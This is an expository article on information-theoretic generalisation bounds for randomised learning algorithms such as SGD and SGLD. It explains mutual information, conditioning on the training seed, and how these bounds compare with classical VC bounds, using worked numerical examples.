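# Generalisation bounds that depend on a learning algorithm's internal randomness

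## Training data, random seeds and the generalisation gap

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Classical bounds depend on the whole set of models an algorithm might return and ignore how the algorithm arrives at one of them. A second family of bounds takes the algorithm into account, including the randomness of training. Running the same code on the same data with a different random seed produces a different network. If the network depends only weakly on the particular training examples, it cannot have fitted their quirks very closely, so its performance on them is a fair guide to its performance on new data. The strength of this dependence changes with how one treats the seed.

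### Sample, loss and gap

A training sample S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) consists of n examples, which the theory assumes to be independent draws from a single unknown distribution D. In image classification an example is a picture together with its label. A model w is, for a neural network, one complete setting of the weights, and a loss function ℓ(w, z) scores its prediction on the example z. The usual choice for classification is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of a model is its average over new data,

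L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)], with Z a fresh draw from D,

and its training loss is the average over the sample,

L_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, Zᵢ).

The generalisation gap is L(w) − L_S(w). A network that labels every training image correctly and mislabels 14% of new ones has a gap of 0.14. Experimenters cannot compute L(w) exactly because D is unknown, so they estimate it on held-out test data. A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has a gap close to zero, but it mislabels 90% of pictures when there are ten equally common classes.

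If a model is chosen before S is collected, its generalisation gap averages zero over samples. The difficulty comes entirely from the trained model's dependence on S.

### The algorithm and its seed

*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) expresses a randomised algorithm as a function W = A(S, R), where W is the trained model, S is the training sample, and the seed R stands for all other randomness and is independent of S. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the conditional distribution of W given S, which describes how often each model results when the sample is fixed and the seed is repeatedly redrawn.

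The function from seeds to models contains more information than the distribution over models, because the distribution does not show which seed produced which model. For example, let the data S and the seed R be independent fair coin flips, each coded 0 or 1, and let the algorithm A output a model W that is 0 if S and R agree and 1 if they differ. W is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is, so W alone gives no information about S, but W and R together determine it exactly.

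The algorithm of most interest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks. At step t it computes a gradient g of the loss on a small batch of examples Bₜ, the minibatch, and moves the weights a short way against it:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ g(wₜ, Bₜ),

where ηₜ is the step size. The minibatch order V is the part of the seed that fixes B₁, B₂ and so on. London (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treats the case of one example per step, in which V is just a list of T indices between 1 and n. Given that list and a starting point, SGD is an ordinary deterministic procedure.

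In practice R contains more than V. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the random initial weights, the shuffling of the data, random alterations of the training examples (data augmentation) and operations such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Partohaghighi (2026) notes in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* that the randomness in plain SGD may come only from the initial weights and the sampling or ordering of the data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a variant of SGD, adds Gaussian noise to every step, and that noise is also part of R.

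Hardware is another source of randomness, because some routines for graphics processors return very slightly different results from one call to the next. Users of cuDNN, the library that *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* examines, cannot seed this behaviour. They can only switch it off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%. The experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) removed all randomness from the training algorithm. Predictions were then identical from run to run on ordinary processors, but the hardware still caused differences on specialised ones. In the theory, hardware noise is part of R, but nobody can write it down, which is a problem for any bound that requires knowledge of the full seed.

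Varying one part of the seed can produce nearly all the variation between runs, so the variation can't be divided into separate shares for each part. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares sets of 4,000 training runs. After 64 passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when everything varied and 0.158 when only the initial weights varied, with data order and augmentation fixed. In runs of only 4 passes, the difference was larger, 0.45 against 0.38. Because training is so sensitive to small changes, fixing V leaves W far from determined. For language models, where each run is expensive, *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with different data orders.

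### Measures of dependence

The bounds require a numerical measure of how strongly W depends on S. All logarithms here are natural, so information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q is the expected log ratio of their densities, with the expectation under P:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ln(P/Q)].

The KL divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two coins gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of P from Q is zero only when P and Q are the same, and it is infinite when an event has positive probability under P but probability zero under Q.

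Mutual information, I(W;S), is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of W and S and the product of their separate distributions, which equals the joint distribution when W and S are independent. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, write it equivalently as the entropy of W minus the entropy of W that remains once S is known, where entropy is the average of minus the log probability. If W is only a copy of one fair bit in the sample, I(W;S) = ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Hellström and colleagues point out that the mutual information is infinite if W is a deterministic function of S and both are continuous.

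The conditional mutual information I(W;S|R) is the information that W carries about S when the seed R is known, averaged over seeds. In the two-coin example, I(W;S) is 0 and I(W;S|R) is ln 2. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) call the value for one fixed seed the disintegrated mutual information in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*. Suppose the algorithm copies the data bit when the seed is heads and outputs 0 when it is tails. The disintegrated values are then ln 2 and 0, so I(W;S|R) is half of ln 2, about 0.35.

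One more definition concerns the loss. A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if

E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ,

which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Anything confined to an interval [a, b] qualifies with σ = (b − a)/2, so the 0–1 loss has σ = 1/2. Averaging n independent copies divides σ by √n: over 50,000 examples it falls to about 0.0022.

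### The classical bound

Uniform convergence means that training loss is close to expected loss for every model in a class H at once. Such a bound holds for whichever model the algorithm returns, so it needs no information about the algorithm. For a finite class and a loss in [0, 1], the proof takes a few lines. The version below extends the one in Alquier (2021), *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, to gaps of either sign.

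Fix one model w and a threshold ε. For any t > 0, the gap exceeds ε exactly when exp(nt[L(w) − L_S(w)]) exceeds exp(ntε). Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds c with probability at most its mean divided by c) therefore gives

P(L(w) − L_S(w) > ε) ≤ E[exp(nt[L(w) − L_S(w)])] · exp(−ntε).

If the losses are independent and lie in [0, 1], Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expectation on the right by exp(nt²/8). The product exp(nt²/8 − ntε) is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers gaps below −ε, so the probability that the absolute gap exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

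Now let w range over the class. The probability that at least one of the |H| models has a gap larger than ε is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every model in H satisfies

|L(w) − L_S(w)| ≤ sqrt( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

Alquier reads the logarithm of the number of models as the price of learning from the data which of them is best.

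For one model fixed in advance, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is only 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points of error. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the class has 2 to the power 32,000,000 members, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million and the bound is the square root of 22.2 million over 100,000, which is about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous and would hold for any network. The confidence level has almost no effect, since tightening δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only about 11 nats to the 22.2 million. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require either about 1.1 billion examples or, with the same 50,000 examples, a network of 44 parameters.

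Real-valued weights make H infinite, and the sum over models then gives no useful bound. The classical remedy is to count labellings instead of models. A class shatters a set of points if its models can produce every possible assignment of two labels to those points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Once n exceeds d, the class can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings of n points, a number that grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, the total number of possible labellings. The resulting bound on every model's gap is sqrt(C(d + ln(1/δ))/n) for some constant C. A finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence over all data distributions.

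The VC dimension need not correspond to the number of parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard counterexample, the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, the VC dimension does grow with the number of weights, and the VC bound is no more useful than a crude count of parameters.

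### Random labels

One might hope that sharper constants, or a cleverer measure of the class, would rescue the classical approach. A well-known experiment from a decade ago did a good deal to end that hope. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced the labels with random ones. They then trained standard networks on the result without changing the architecture, the optimiser or its settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters and no explicit regularisation, gave these results:

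| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% | 0.14 |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% | 0.90 |

When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly, and the gap rose steadily with the share of random labels. The result was similar on the larger ImageNet collection, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes: the network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights, where d is now the number of input values, can represent any labelling of n examples. For CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, that is about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the tested networks.

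The VC bound holds for every data distribution, and its value depends only on the class, n and δ. It must be at least about 0.90 to cover the random labels, and it has the same value on the true labels, where the actual gap is 0.14. For a network with no training errors, it can therefore guarantee nothing better than a 90% error rate, which is what guessing achieves. Rademacher complexity, a refinement that measures how well a class can match random ±1 labels on the actual inputs, is no more informative here. The experiment comes close to measuring it directly, and the result is near the maximum value of 1.

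Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why, even if SGD reaches only a small part of the class, this effective class is still too complex for uniform convergence. On random labels every model has a high expected loss, so if the effective class were simple enough for uniform convergence, the training loss would have to be high too, but it was zero.

Replacing the class with a worst-case property of the algorithm is not enough either. Uniform stability, for instance, limits how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced, whatever the sample. This includes randomly labelled samples, so uniform stability cannot distinguish the two rows of the table, which come from the same algorithm. A quantity that depends on both the algorithm and the data distribution, such as mutual information, can distinguish them, because the same SGD code can have a different I(W;S) for each distribution.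 Harutyunyan and colleagues credit the random-label result with starting the search for bounds that depend on both.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which require a finite VC dimension only for a guarantee that covers all distributions. A network may generalise well on one distribution without such a guarantee. Hellström and colleagues do not rule out refined uniform-convergence arguments about deep networks, although Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had already constructed a learning problem in which uniform convergence fails even when restricted to the models that SGD returns.

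### Four ways to treat the seed

The simplest way to handle a randomised algorithm's R is to average over it. The bound then concerns the expected gap over both samples and seeds, and uses I(W;S), which depends on the algorithm only through the distribution of its outputs given the data. Randomness only helps here; in the two-coin example, W is independent of S, so the expected gap is zero. But I(W;S) is notoriously hard to estimate for a real network, because it involves the probability of every setting of the weights across all seeds and samples. PAC-Bayes bounds also average over the outputs, but they hold with high probability over the sample. They compare the distribution of outputs, called the posterior, with a prior fixed before the data are seen.

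Conditioning on the seed R means treating it as known and measuring I(W;S|R) or its disintegrated version. Because the seed is independent of the data, I(W;S|R) is never smaller than I(W;S), and in the two-coin example it is ln 2 instead of 0. Conditioning can still help because the conditional quantity is often much easier to bound. Negrea and colleagues condition only on the minibatch order when they study SGLD. The analyst then knows which steps used which example, while the Gaussian noise stays random and keeps the mutual information finite. Conditioning on the whole seed leaves the data as the only source of randomness, and the mutual information can then be infinite if the weights and data are continuous.

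Both treatments assume that R is independent of S. This assumption fails if someone trains with a hundred seeds and keeps the run with the lowest training loss. London allows for this by letting the distribution over seeds depend on the data. The user fixes a prior over seeds and can then use the data to choose any posterior, but the bound includes a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two. Keeping one of a hundred equally likely seeds gives a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, compared with 22.2 million nats for choosing freely among all settings of a million weights. However, these bounds also require the algorithm to be stable. London applies them to a form of SGD that shifts its sampling towards more useful examples as training proceeds.

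A practitioner usually has one sample and one trained network, and a guarantee about averages may be a poor guide to that network's gap. Suppose that one seed in a hundred gives a model with a gap of 0.9 and all the others give a gap of zero. The average gap is 0.009, far below the gap for the bad seed. A single-draw bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the seed jointly, for the single model that the run returns, and at δ = 0.001 it has to cover the bad seed too. Hellström and colleagues consider this arguably the most relevant kind of bound for deep learning. However, each such bound applies to one particular posterior, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound covers all posteriors at once. Many single-draw bounds also replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large density ratios.

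## How mutual information between data and output limits the gap

### From data exploration to learning algorithms

The idea of limiting overfitting through mutual information comes from a neighbouring problem, the bias in results that people report after exploring their data. An analyst who correlates 2,000 genes with weight loss and reports the strongest correlation will usually report too high a value, because the winning gene owes part of its lead to noise. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, describe this as a choice among m statistics φ₁, …, φₘ with true means μ₁, …, μₘ. The analyst looks at the data and reports statistic number T. Had the analyst fixed T in advance, the reported value would be right on average. If each φᵢ is σ-sub-Gaussian, they prove that

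|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ sqrt(2 I(T; φ₁, …, φₘ)).

Suppose an analyst selects the largest of m = 100 independent standard normal variables. The selected index T is equally likely to be any of the hundred and is determined by the values, so the information is ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and the bound is 3.03. The true mean of the maximum is 2.51, and the bound gets closer to the true mean as m grows. If the analyst instead picks at random among the ten largest values, the information falls to ln 10 nats, the bound to 2.15 and the true bias to about 1.73.

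A learning algorithm makes the same kind of choice. The statistics are the training losses of all the models it could return, and T is the model W that it does return. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, carried the argument over. They allowed infinitely many models, and they replaced the information that W carries about the list of training losses with I(W;S), which is never smaller but is often much easier to evaluate. If ℓ(w, Z) is σ-sub-Gaussian for every model w, then

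|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ sqrt(2σ² I(W;S) / n),

where the expectation is over both the sample and the seed.

### The proof

The main tool is the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula for KL divergence. For any function F for which E_Q[exp(F)] is finite,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − ln E_Q[exp(F)],

with equality when F is the log ratio of the two densities. To see why, multiply the density of Q by exp(F), rescale so that the total probability is 1, and call the result Q_F. Writing out the logarithms shows that KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖Q_F) equals the right-hand side, and KL(P‖Q_F) cannot be negative.

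Now let P be the joint distribution of W and S. Let Q be the product of their separate distributions, which pairs the sample with a model W′ that had nothing to do with it. The KL divergence between them is I(W;S). For F take λ times the gap g(w, s) = L(w) − L_s(w), where λ is any real number. The formula becomes

I(W;S) ≥ λ E[g(W, S)] − ln E[exp(λ g(W′, S))].

The last term involves only a model unrelated to the sample, and there both assumptions enter. Fix W′ = w. Since the examples are independent, the expectation splits into a product of n factors, one for each example:

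E[exp(λ g(w, S))] = Πᵢ E[exp((λ/n)(L(w) − ℓ(w, Zᵢ)))].

The sub-Gaussian assumption limits each factor to exp(λ²σ²/(2n²)), so the product is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). This limit is the same for every w and therefore survives averaging over W′. Writing G for the expected gap,

I(W;S) ≥ λG − λ²σ²/(2n) for every real λ.

The right-hand side is largest at λ = nG/σ², where it equals nG²/(2σ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

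This version follows Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, who apply the formula to the gap. Xu and Raginsky applied it to the training loss, which requires that loss to stay sub-Gaussian when the model is random too, and the assumption does not guarantee this. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, give the example of the loss w + z, with Z standard normal and W drawn from a Cauchy distribution. This loss is sub-Gaussian for each fixed w, but once w is random, its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Subtracting L(w) before applying the formula avoids this problem.

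### The bound in numbers

For a loss in [0, 1], σ is 1/2 and the bound simplifies to sqrt(I(W;S)/(2n)). With n = 50,000 examples and 1,000 nats of information, the bound is 0.1, or ten percentage points of error. Quadrupling the information doubles the bound. At 100,000 nats, or two per example, the bound reaches 1 and is vacuous.

The mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible models. For a million 32-bit weights, this maximum is 22.2 million nats, which gives the same bound as uniform convergence, about 15. The mutual-information bound is therefore no looser even in the worst case, but any improvement depends on training extracting only a tiny fraction of the information the weights could store.

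Networks that fit their training data perfectly allow a sharper statement. For a loss in [0, 1] and zero training loss, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive

E[L(W)] ≤ 1 − exp(−I(W;S)/n) ≤ I(W;S)/n,

which turns the same 1,000 nats into an error of at most 2% instead of 10%. They point out that Olivier Catoni had published an equivalent bound about a decade before Xu and Raginsky, with little notice. Read backwards, the inequality limits the information from below: a network with no training errors and an expected error of 14% must carry at least 7,500 nats about its 50,000 examples.

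In the random-label experiment, a network reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes. Anyone who has the images can recover every label from the network, and the images alone give no hint of the labels, so the network must carry at least 50,000 × ln 10 nats, about 115,000. At that amount, the square-root bound is 1.07, which is vacuous, and the bound for zero training loss is 0.90, the error rate of guessing. True labels are largely predictable from the images, so the same network trained on them need not carry nearly as much information.

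### How the seed lowers the information

I(W;S) averages over the seed, so it measures how much the distribution of the model W changes from one sample S to another. W carries less information about S when these distributions overlap more.

A sample mean with added noise shows the size of the effect. Let each example be a normal vector in d dimensions, with variance σ² in every coordinate; in this example σ² is the variance of the data and has nothing to do with the loss. The algorithm returns the sample mean plus independent Gaussian noise of variance τ² per coordinate, which the seed supplies. Across samples, each coordinate of W has variance σ²/n + τ². Once S is known, only τ² remains. The entropy of a d-dimensional normal vector with variance v in each coordinate is (d/2) ln(2πe v), and subtracting the two entropies gives

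I(W;S) = (d/2) ln(1 + σ²/(nτ²)).

For d = 1,000, σ = 1 and n = 50,000, the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.00447 per coordinate. The table below gives the mutual information, and its last column shows how much the noise adds to the expected squared error ‖w − z‖².

| Noise τ | I(W;S) in nats | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0447 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.00447 | 347 | 0.02 |
| 0.000447 | 2,308 | 0.0002 |
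| 0 | infinite | 0 |

Adding noise as large as the sampling error hides most of what the mean reveals about the data and reduces accuracy only slightly. Without noise, W determines the mean of S exactly, and the mutual information between W and S is infinite, as it is for any deterministic algorithm with continuous data and weights.

Yet the expected gap in squared error is 0.04 in every row, because noise that is independent of the data raises training loss and expected loss equally. Infinite information therefore does not imply overfitting. The theorem above does not apply directly to this loss, which has no single sub-Gaussian parameter valid for all w. On a real computer, the weights have finite precision, so the information is finite, but the only general limit on it is the weights' storage capacity of 22.2 million nats.

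Adding randomness to an algorithm does not always make the mutual information I(W;S) between its output W and the data S finite. Bu and colleagues give an example in which the models are directions w in the plane, the data are standard normal vectors z, and the loss is −⟨w, z⟩, so the best fit to a sample points along its mean. The algorithm returns this direction with probability 0.05 and otherwise rotates it by a uniformly random angle. This makes the expected gap a twentieth of what it would be if the algorithm always returned the best fit. But I(W;S) is still infinite, because the algorithm sometimes returns the exact best fit.

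Xu and Raginsky also looked for the best kind of randomness by minimising the average training loss plus I(W;S)/β, where β sets the weight on fitting the data. Computing I(W;S) requires the data distribution, so they replaced it with an upper bound, the KL divergence from a distribution Q fixed in advance. The solution is the Gibbs algorithm, which draws w with probability proportional to Q(w) exp(−β L_S(w)). At β = 0 its output does not depend on the data, and as β grows it concentrates on the models with the lowest training loss. For losses in [0, 1], its mutual information is at most 2β, so the expected gap is at most sqrt(β/n). An earlier direct argument gives a bound of β/(2n). With β = 1,000 and n = 50,000, the two bounds are 0.14 and 0.01, so even for a well-behaved randomised algorithm, the bound from mutual information can be fourteen times larger than the direct one.

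### One example at a time

Bu and colleagues reduce the loss by measuring the information that W carries about each example separately. The expected gap is an average of n differences. The i-th difference compares the loss of W on a fresh example with its loss on Zᵢ, so the theorem applies to each with a sample of size one:

|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ sqrt(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)).

This is never worse than the bound for the whole sample. By the chain rule, I(W;S) is the sum over i of I(W;Zᵢ | Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁), the information about each example when the earlier ones are known. Because Zᵢ is independent of the earlier examples, this conditional information equals the information about Zᵢ in W and the earlier examples together, which is at least I(W;Zᵢ). Hence Σᵢ I(W;Zᵢ) ≤ I(W;S). The square root is concave, so an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality),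 and

(1/n) Σᵢ sqrt(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)) ≤ sqrt(2σ² Σᵢ I(W;Zᵢ) / n) ≤ sqrt(2σ² I(W;S) / n).

The individual-sample bound can be zero even when W carries information about the whole sample. For example, if the examples are two or more independent fair bits and W is 1 when their sum is odd and 0 otherwise, W carries ln 2 nats about the sample but none about any single bit. The expected gap is therefore also zero.

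The new bound is also finite for many deterministic algorithms, because the other n − 1 examples now do the work of noise. In the Gaussian problem without added noise, each coordinate of the sample mean has a squared correlation of 1/n with the same coordinate of Zᵢ, which gives

I(W;Zᵢ) = (d/2) ln(n/(n − 1)),

or about d/(2n) nats. The expected squared error is σ²d(1 + 1/n) on new data and σ²d(1 − 1/n) on the training data, so the true gap is 2σ²d/n. Bu and colleagues deal with the unbounded loss by noting that the gap is positive here, so the proof needs only the lower tail of the loss, which is light enough. Their bound is

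σ²d · ((n + 1)/n) · sqrt(2 ln(n/(n − 1))),

roughly σ²d · sqrt(2/n). With d = 1 and σ = 1 it is 0.143 at n = 100, where the true gap is 0.02. At n = 10,000 it is 0.0141 against 0.0002. The bound is about 7 times too large in one case and 71 times in the other, and it gets relatively worse as data accumulate.

*Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) traces the slow rate to the square root. The information falls as 1/n but the spread of the loss stays constant, so the square root of their product falls only as 1/√n. *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (2022) develops one remedy, which is to work with the excess of a model's loss over that of the best possible model. Since the best model is fixed, subtracting its loss leaves the expected gap unchanged. In the Gaussian problem with d = 1, the excess has a standard deviation of about 2σ²/√n. Substituting this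 for the sub-Gaussian parameter, with 1/(2n) nats of information, gives 2σ²/n, the true gap. This calculation is heuristic because the excess is not strictly sub-Gaussian, but *Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Error Bound for the Quadratic Gaussian Problem* (Zhou, Tian and Liu, 2023) proves a bound that matches the true gap, including the constant. Its proof also starts from individual examples, and it applies the change from joint to product distribution to the generalisation error instead of the loss. The looseness in this example thus came from how the earlier proof used mutual information, not from mutual information itself.

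### Averages, tails and an unknown distribution

All these bounds concern an average over samples and seeds, in which positive and negative gaps may cancel. Cancellation is a minor problem: Xu and Raginsky bound the average absolute gap by adding only ln 2 to the information, which leaves the figure of 0.1 for 1,000 nats essentially unchanged. A guarantee for most runs costs far more. Their theorem for that case, rearranged, states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and seed

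|L(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ sqrt((8σ²/n)(I(W;S)/δ + ln(2/δ))).

For n = 50,000, I(W;S) = 1,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.89, and at δ = 0.01 it is vacuous. Dividing the information by δ is less wasteful than it looks, because I(W;S) is an average and can be far lower than the information carried by the output in some runs. An algorithm might return a fixed model in 95% of its runs and a model carrying 20,000 nats in the rest, and I(W;S) would still be about 1,000 nats.

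The other difficulty is that I(W;S) depends on the unknown distribution D, and a practitioner has only one sample. Replacing P_W, the true distribution of W, with any fixed Q still gives a valid bound, but adds KL(P_W‖Q) to the information term. Estimating I(W;S) is also hard in general, because S has n times as many dimensions as a single example. I(W;Zᵢ) avoids that growth, and Bu and colleagues estimated it for logistic regression with two input features by training on 5,000 independent samples. The resulting bound fell with n much as the true gap did. For a network with a million weights, W alone has too many dimensions for such an estimate to be feasible. Analysts therefore look for algorithms whose structure lets them derive a bound on the information, as Bu and colleagues do for SGLD.

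Recent work has improved the bounds that hold for most runs more than the bounds on the average gap. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) starts from the event that the absolute gap is at least η. Let p be the probability of this event in actual training, and let q be its probability when the model and the sample are independent, where q is at most 2 exp(−nη²/(2σ²)). Recording only whether the event happened cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. So the divergence between coin flips with heads probabilities p and q is at most the divergence between the joint and product distributions, and solving for p gives the guarantee.

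With KL divergence, the method gives 0.45 instead of 0.89 in the example above, though Liu and colleagues class this inequality as equal to the best already known. An average of 1,000 nats cannot guarantee a gap much below 0.45 at this confidence level, because one run out of twenty could carry 20,000 nats, which would permit an average gap of 0.45 in those runs. With other divergences, the method gives several inequalities that are tighter than earlier ones, and one that is new. The new one uses the hockey-stick divergence, which is the largest value of P(E) − γQ(E) over all events E for a chosen γ. It yields a generalisation bound for approximate differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one training record barely alters the distribution of outputs, apart from a small allowance for failure.

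For the average absolute gap, Liu and colleagues' method does not improve on Xu and Raginsky's 2017 bound. At 1,000 nats and n = 50,000 it gives 0.29, which is tighter than the 0.35 that follows from Chu and Raginsky's *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023) but much looser than Xu and Raginsky's 0.10. Liu and colleagues leave open how tight any of their bounds are for algorithms used in practice.

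## What changes when the bound conditions on the seed

Most calculations for real algorithms replace I(W;S) with I(W;S|R), or condition on only part of the seed, such as the minibatch order V. A few lines of algebra show exactly how much this conditioning increases the information.

### The price of knowing the seed

By the chain rule, the information that two variables jointly carry about S is what the first carries plus what the second adds once the first is known. The model and the seed can be taken in either order:

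I(W,R;S) = I(R;S) + I(W;S|R) = I(W;S) + I(R;S|W).

The seed is independent of the data, so I(R;S) = 0 and

I(W;S|R) = I(W;S) + I(R;S|W).

The last term is the extra information the seed gives about the data to someone who already has the model. It is a mutual information, so it is never negative, and conditioning on the seed therefore never lowers the information between the model and the data.

In the earlier example, the algorithm copies a data bit when the seed is heads and outputs 0 when it is tails. If the seed is known, the output gives 0.35 nats of information about the data bit on average. If the seed is unknown, an output of 1 still means that the data bit was 1, but an output of 0 is ambiguous, so I(W;S) is 0.22 nats. The difference of 0.13 nats is I(R;S|W), the average information about the data bit gained by learning whether a 0 came from heads or tails.

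The two-coin example, in which the seed hides the data completely, is the extreme case, and it extends to n bits. Let S be n fair bits, let the seed R be n more fair bits, and let W be S with bit i flipped wherever bit i of R is 1. This is a one-time pad. I(W;S) is still 0, but anyone who knows R can undo the flips and recover S, so I(W;S|R) is n bits, or n ln 2 nats. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) give a version with numbers instead of bits in *Counting on Dummies*. For suitable noise N, publishing either f(S) + N or N alone can be private, but publishing both reveals f(S) exactly.

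The expected gap is again zero, but for a loss in [0, 1] the bound that uses I(W;S|R) is sqrt(n ln 2/(2n)), or about 0.59, for any sample size n.

That 0.59 does say something about individual seeds. For a fixed seed r, A(·, r) is a learning algorithm in its own right, and the theorem of Xu and Raginsky applies to it:

|E[L(W) − L_S(W) | R = r]| ≤ sqrt(2σ² Iʳ(W;S)/n),

where Iʳ(W;S) is the disintegrated mutual information, the value for that one seed. Take the one-time pad with n = 1 and a loss of 1 when W differs from the data bit. If the key is 0, W equals the training bit, the training loss is 0 and the expected loss is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. If the key is 1, W is always wrong on the training bit and the gap is −1/2. These average to zero, but each seed has a gap of size 0.5, and 0.59 is not far above it. Conditioning on the seed thus limits the average size of the gap seed by seed, with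 no cancellation between seeds.

### What conditioning buys

Conditioning on the seed V is useful mainly because analysts can compute the resulting quantity. If the seed is hidden, the distribution of W given S is a mixture over every seed. In a single pass through 50,000 examples, taken one at a time, the number of possible minibatch orders has 213,237 digits, and the KL divergence between two such mixtures has no usable formula. Once V is known, each step of SGLD, given the current weights, has a normal distribution centred on a point that the analyst can calculate. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with means a and b and the same variance v in every coordinate is ‖a − b‖²/(2v).

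Conditioning also allows a better prior. For any distribution Q_r chosen without looking at the data,

Iʳ(W;S) ≤ E[KL(P_{W|S,r} ‖ Q_r)],

where P_{W|S,r} is the distribution of W given the sample and the seed, and equality holds when Q_r is the distribution of W over samples with the seed fixed at r. Q_r plays the role of a PAC-Bayes prior, and it may differ from seed to seed. Suppose an analyst uses the seed to work out P_{W|S,r} but keeps one prior Q for all seeds. The average divergence is then at least I(W;S|R) + I(W;R), so the analyst also pays for whatever the model reveals about the seed. Let the seed be 1,000 initial weights, each standard normal, and let training move each weight by an unrelated, normally distributed amount with variance 0.01. Then I(W;R) is 500 ln 101, about 2,308 nats, which has nothing to do with overfitting. A prior centred on the initial weights avoids this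 charge.

The remaining gain comes from taking the square root before averaging over seeds instead of after. Suppose that n = 50,000, the loss lies in [0, 1], and one seed in 100 leaks 10,000 nats while the rest leak none. The average is I(W;S|R) = 100 nats, so the bound is the square root of 100/100,000, or 0.032. Bounding the gap for each seed first gives 0.32 for the leaky seed and 0 for the others, which averages to 0.0032. Because the square root is concave, averaging last never gives a larger bound. When all the leakage comes equally from a share p of the seeds, averaging last multiplies the bound by √p. Negrea and colleagues prove a bound of this form.

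They also remark that conditioning never improves a theoretical bound. This is true of the information and of any bound that keeps the average under the root, but once the average moves outside, either bound can be smaller. Suppose that the leaky runs in the example all treat the data in the same way and produce visibly larger weights, so that the kind of seed can be identified from the model itself. Then I(W;S) is also 100 nats, and the unconditioned bound is 0.032, ten times the disintegrated one. With the one-time pad, the order reverses, since the unconditioned bound is 0 and the disintegrated bound is 0.59. Negrea and colleagues call their result incomparable with the individual-sample bound of Bu and colleagues for the same reason. The average in Negrea and colleagues' bound is outside the root, which helps, but the unconditioned information is not an upper bound on the disintegrated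 information.

One bound does well in both examples. Hellström and colleagues average over models instead of seeds:

E[L(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ E_W[ sqrt(2σ² KL(P_{S|W} ‖ P_S)/n) ].

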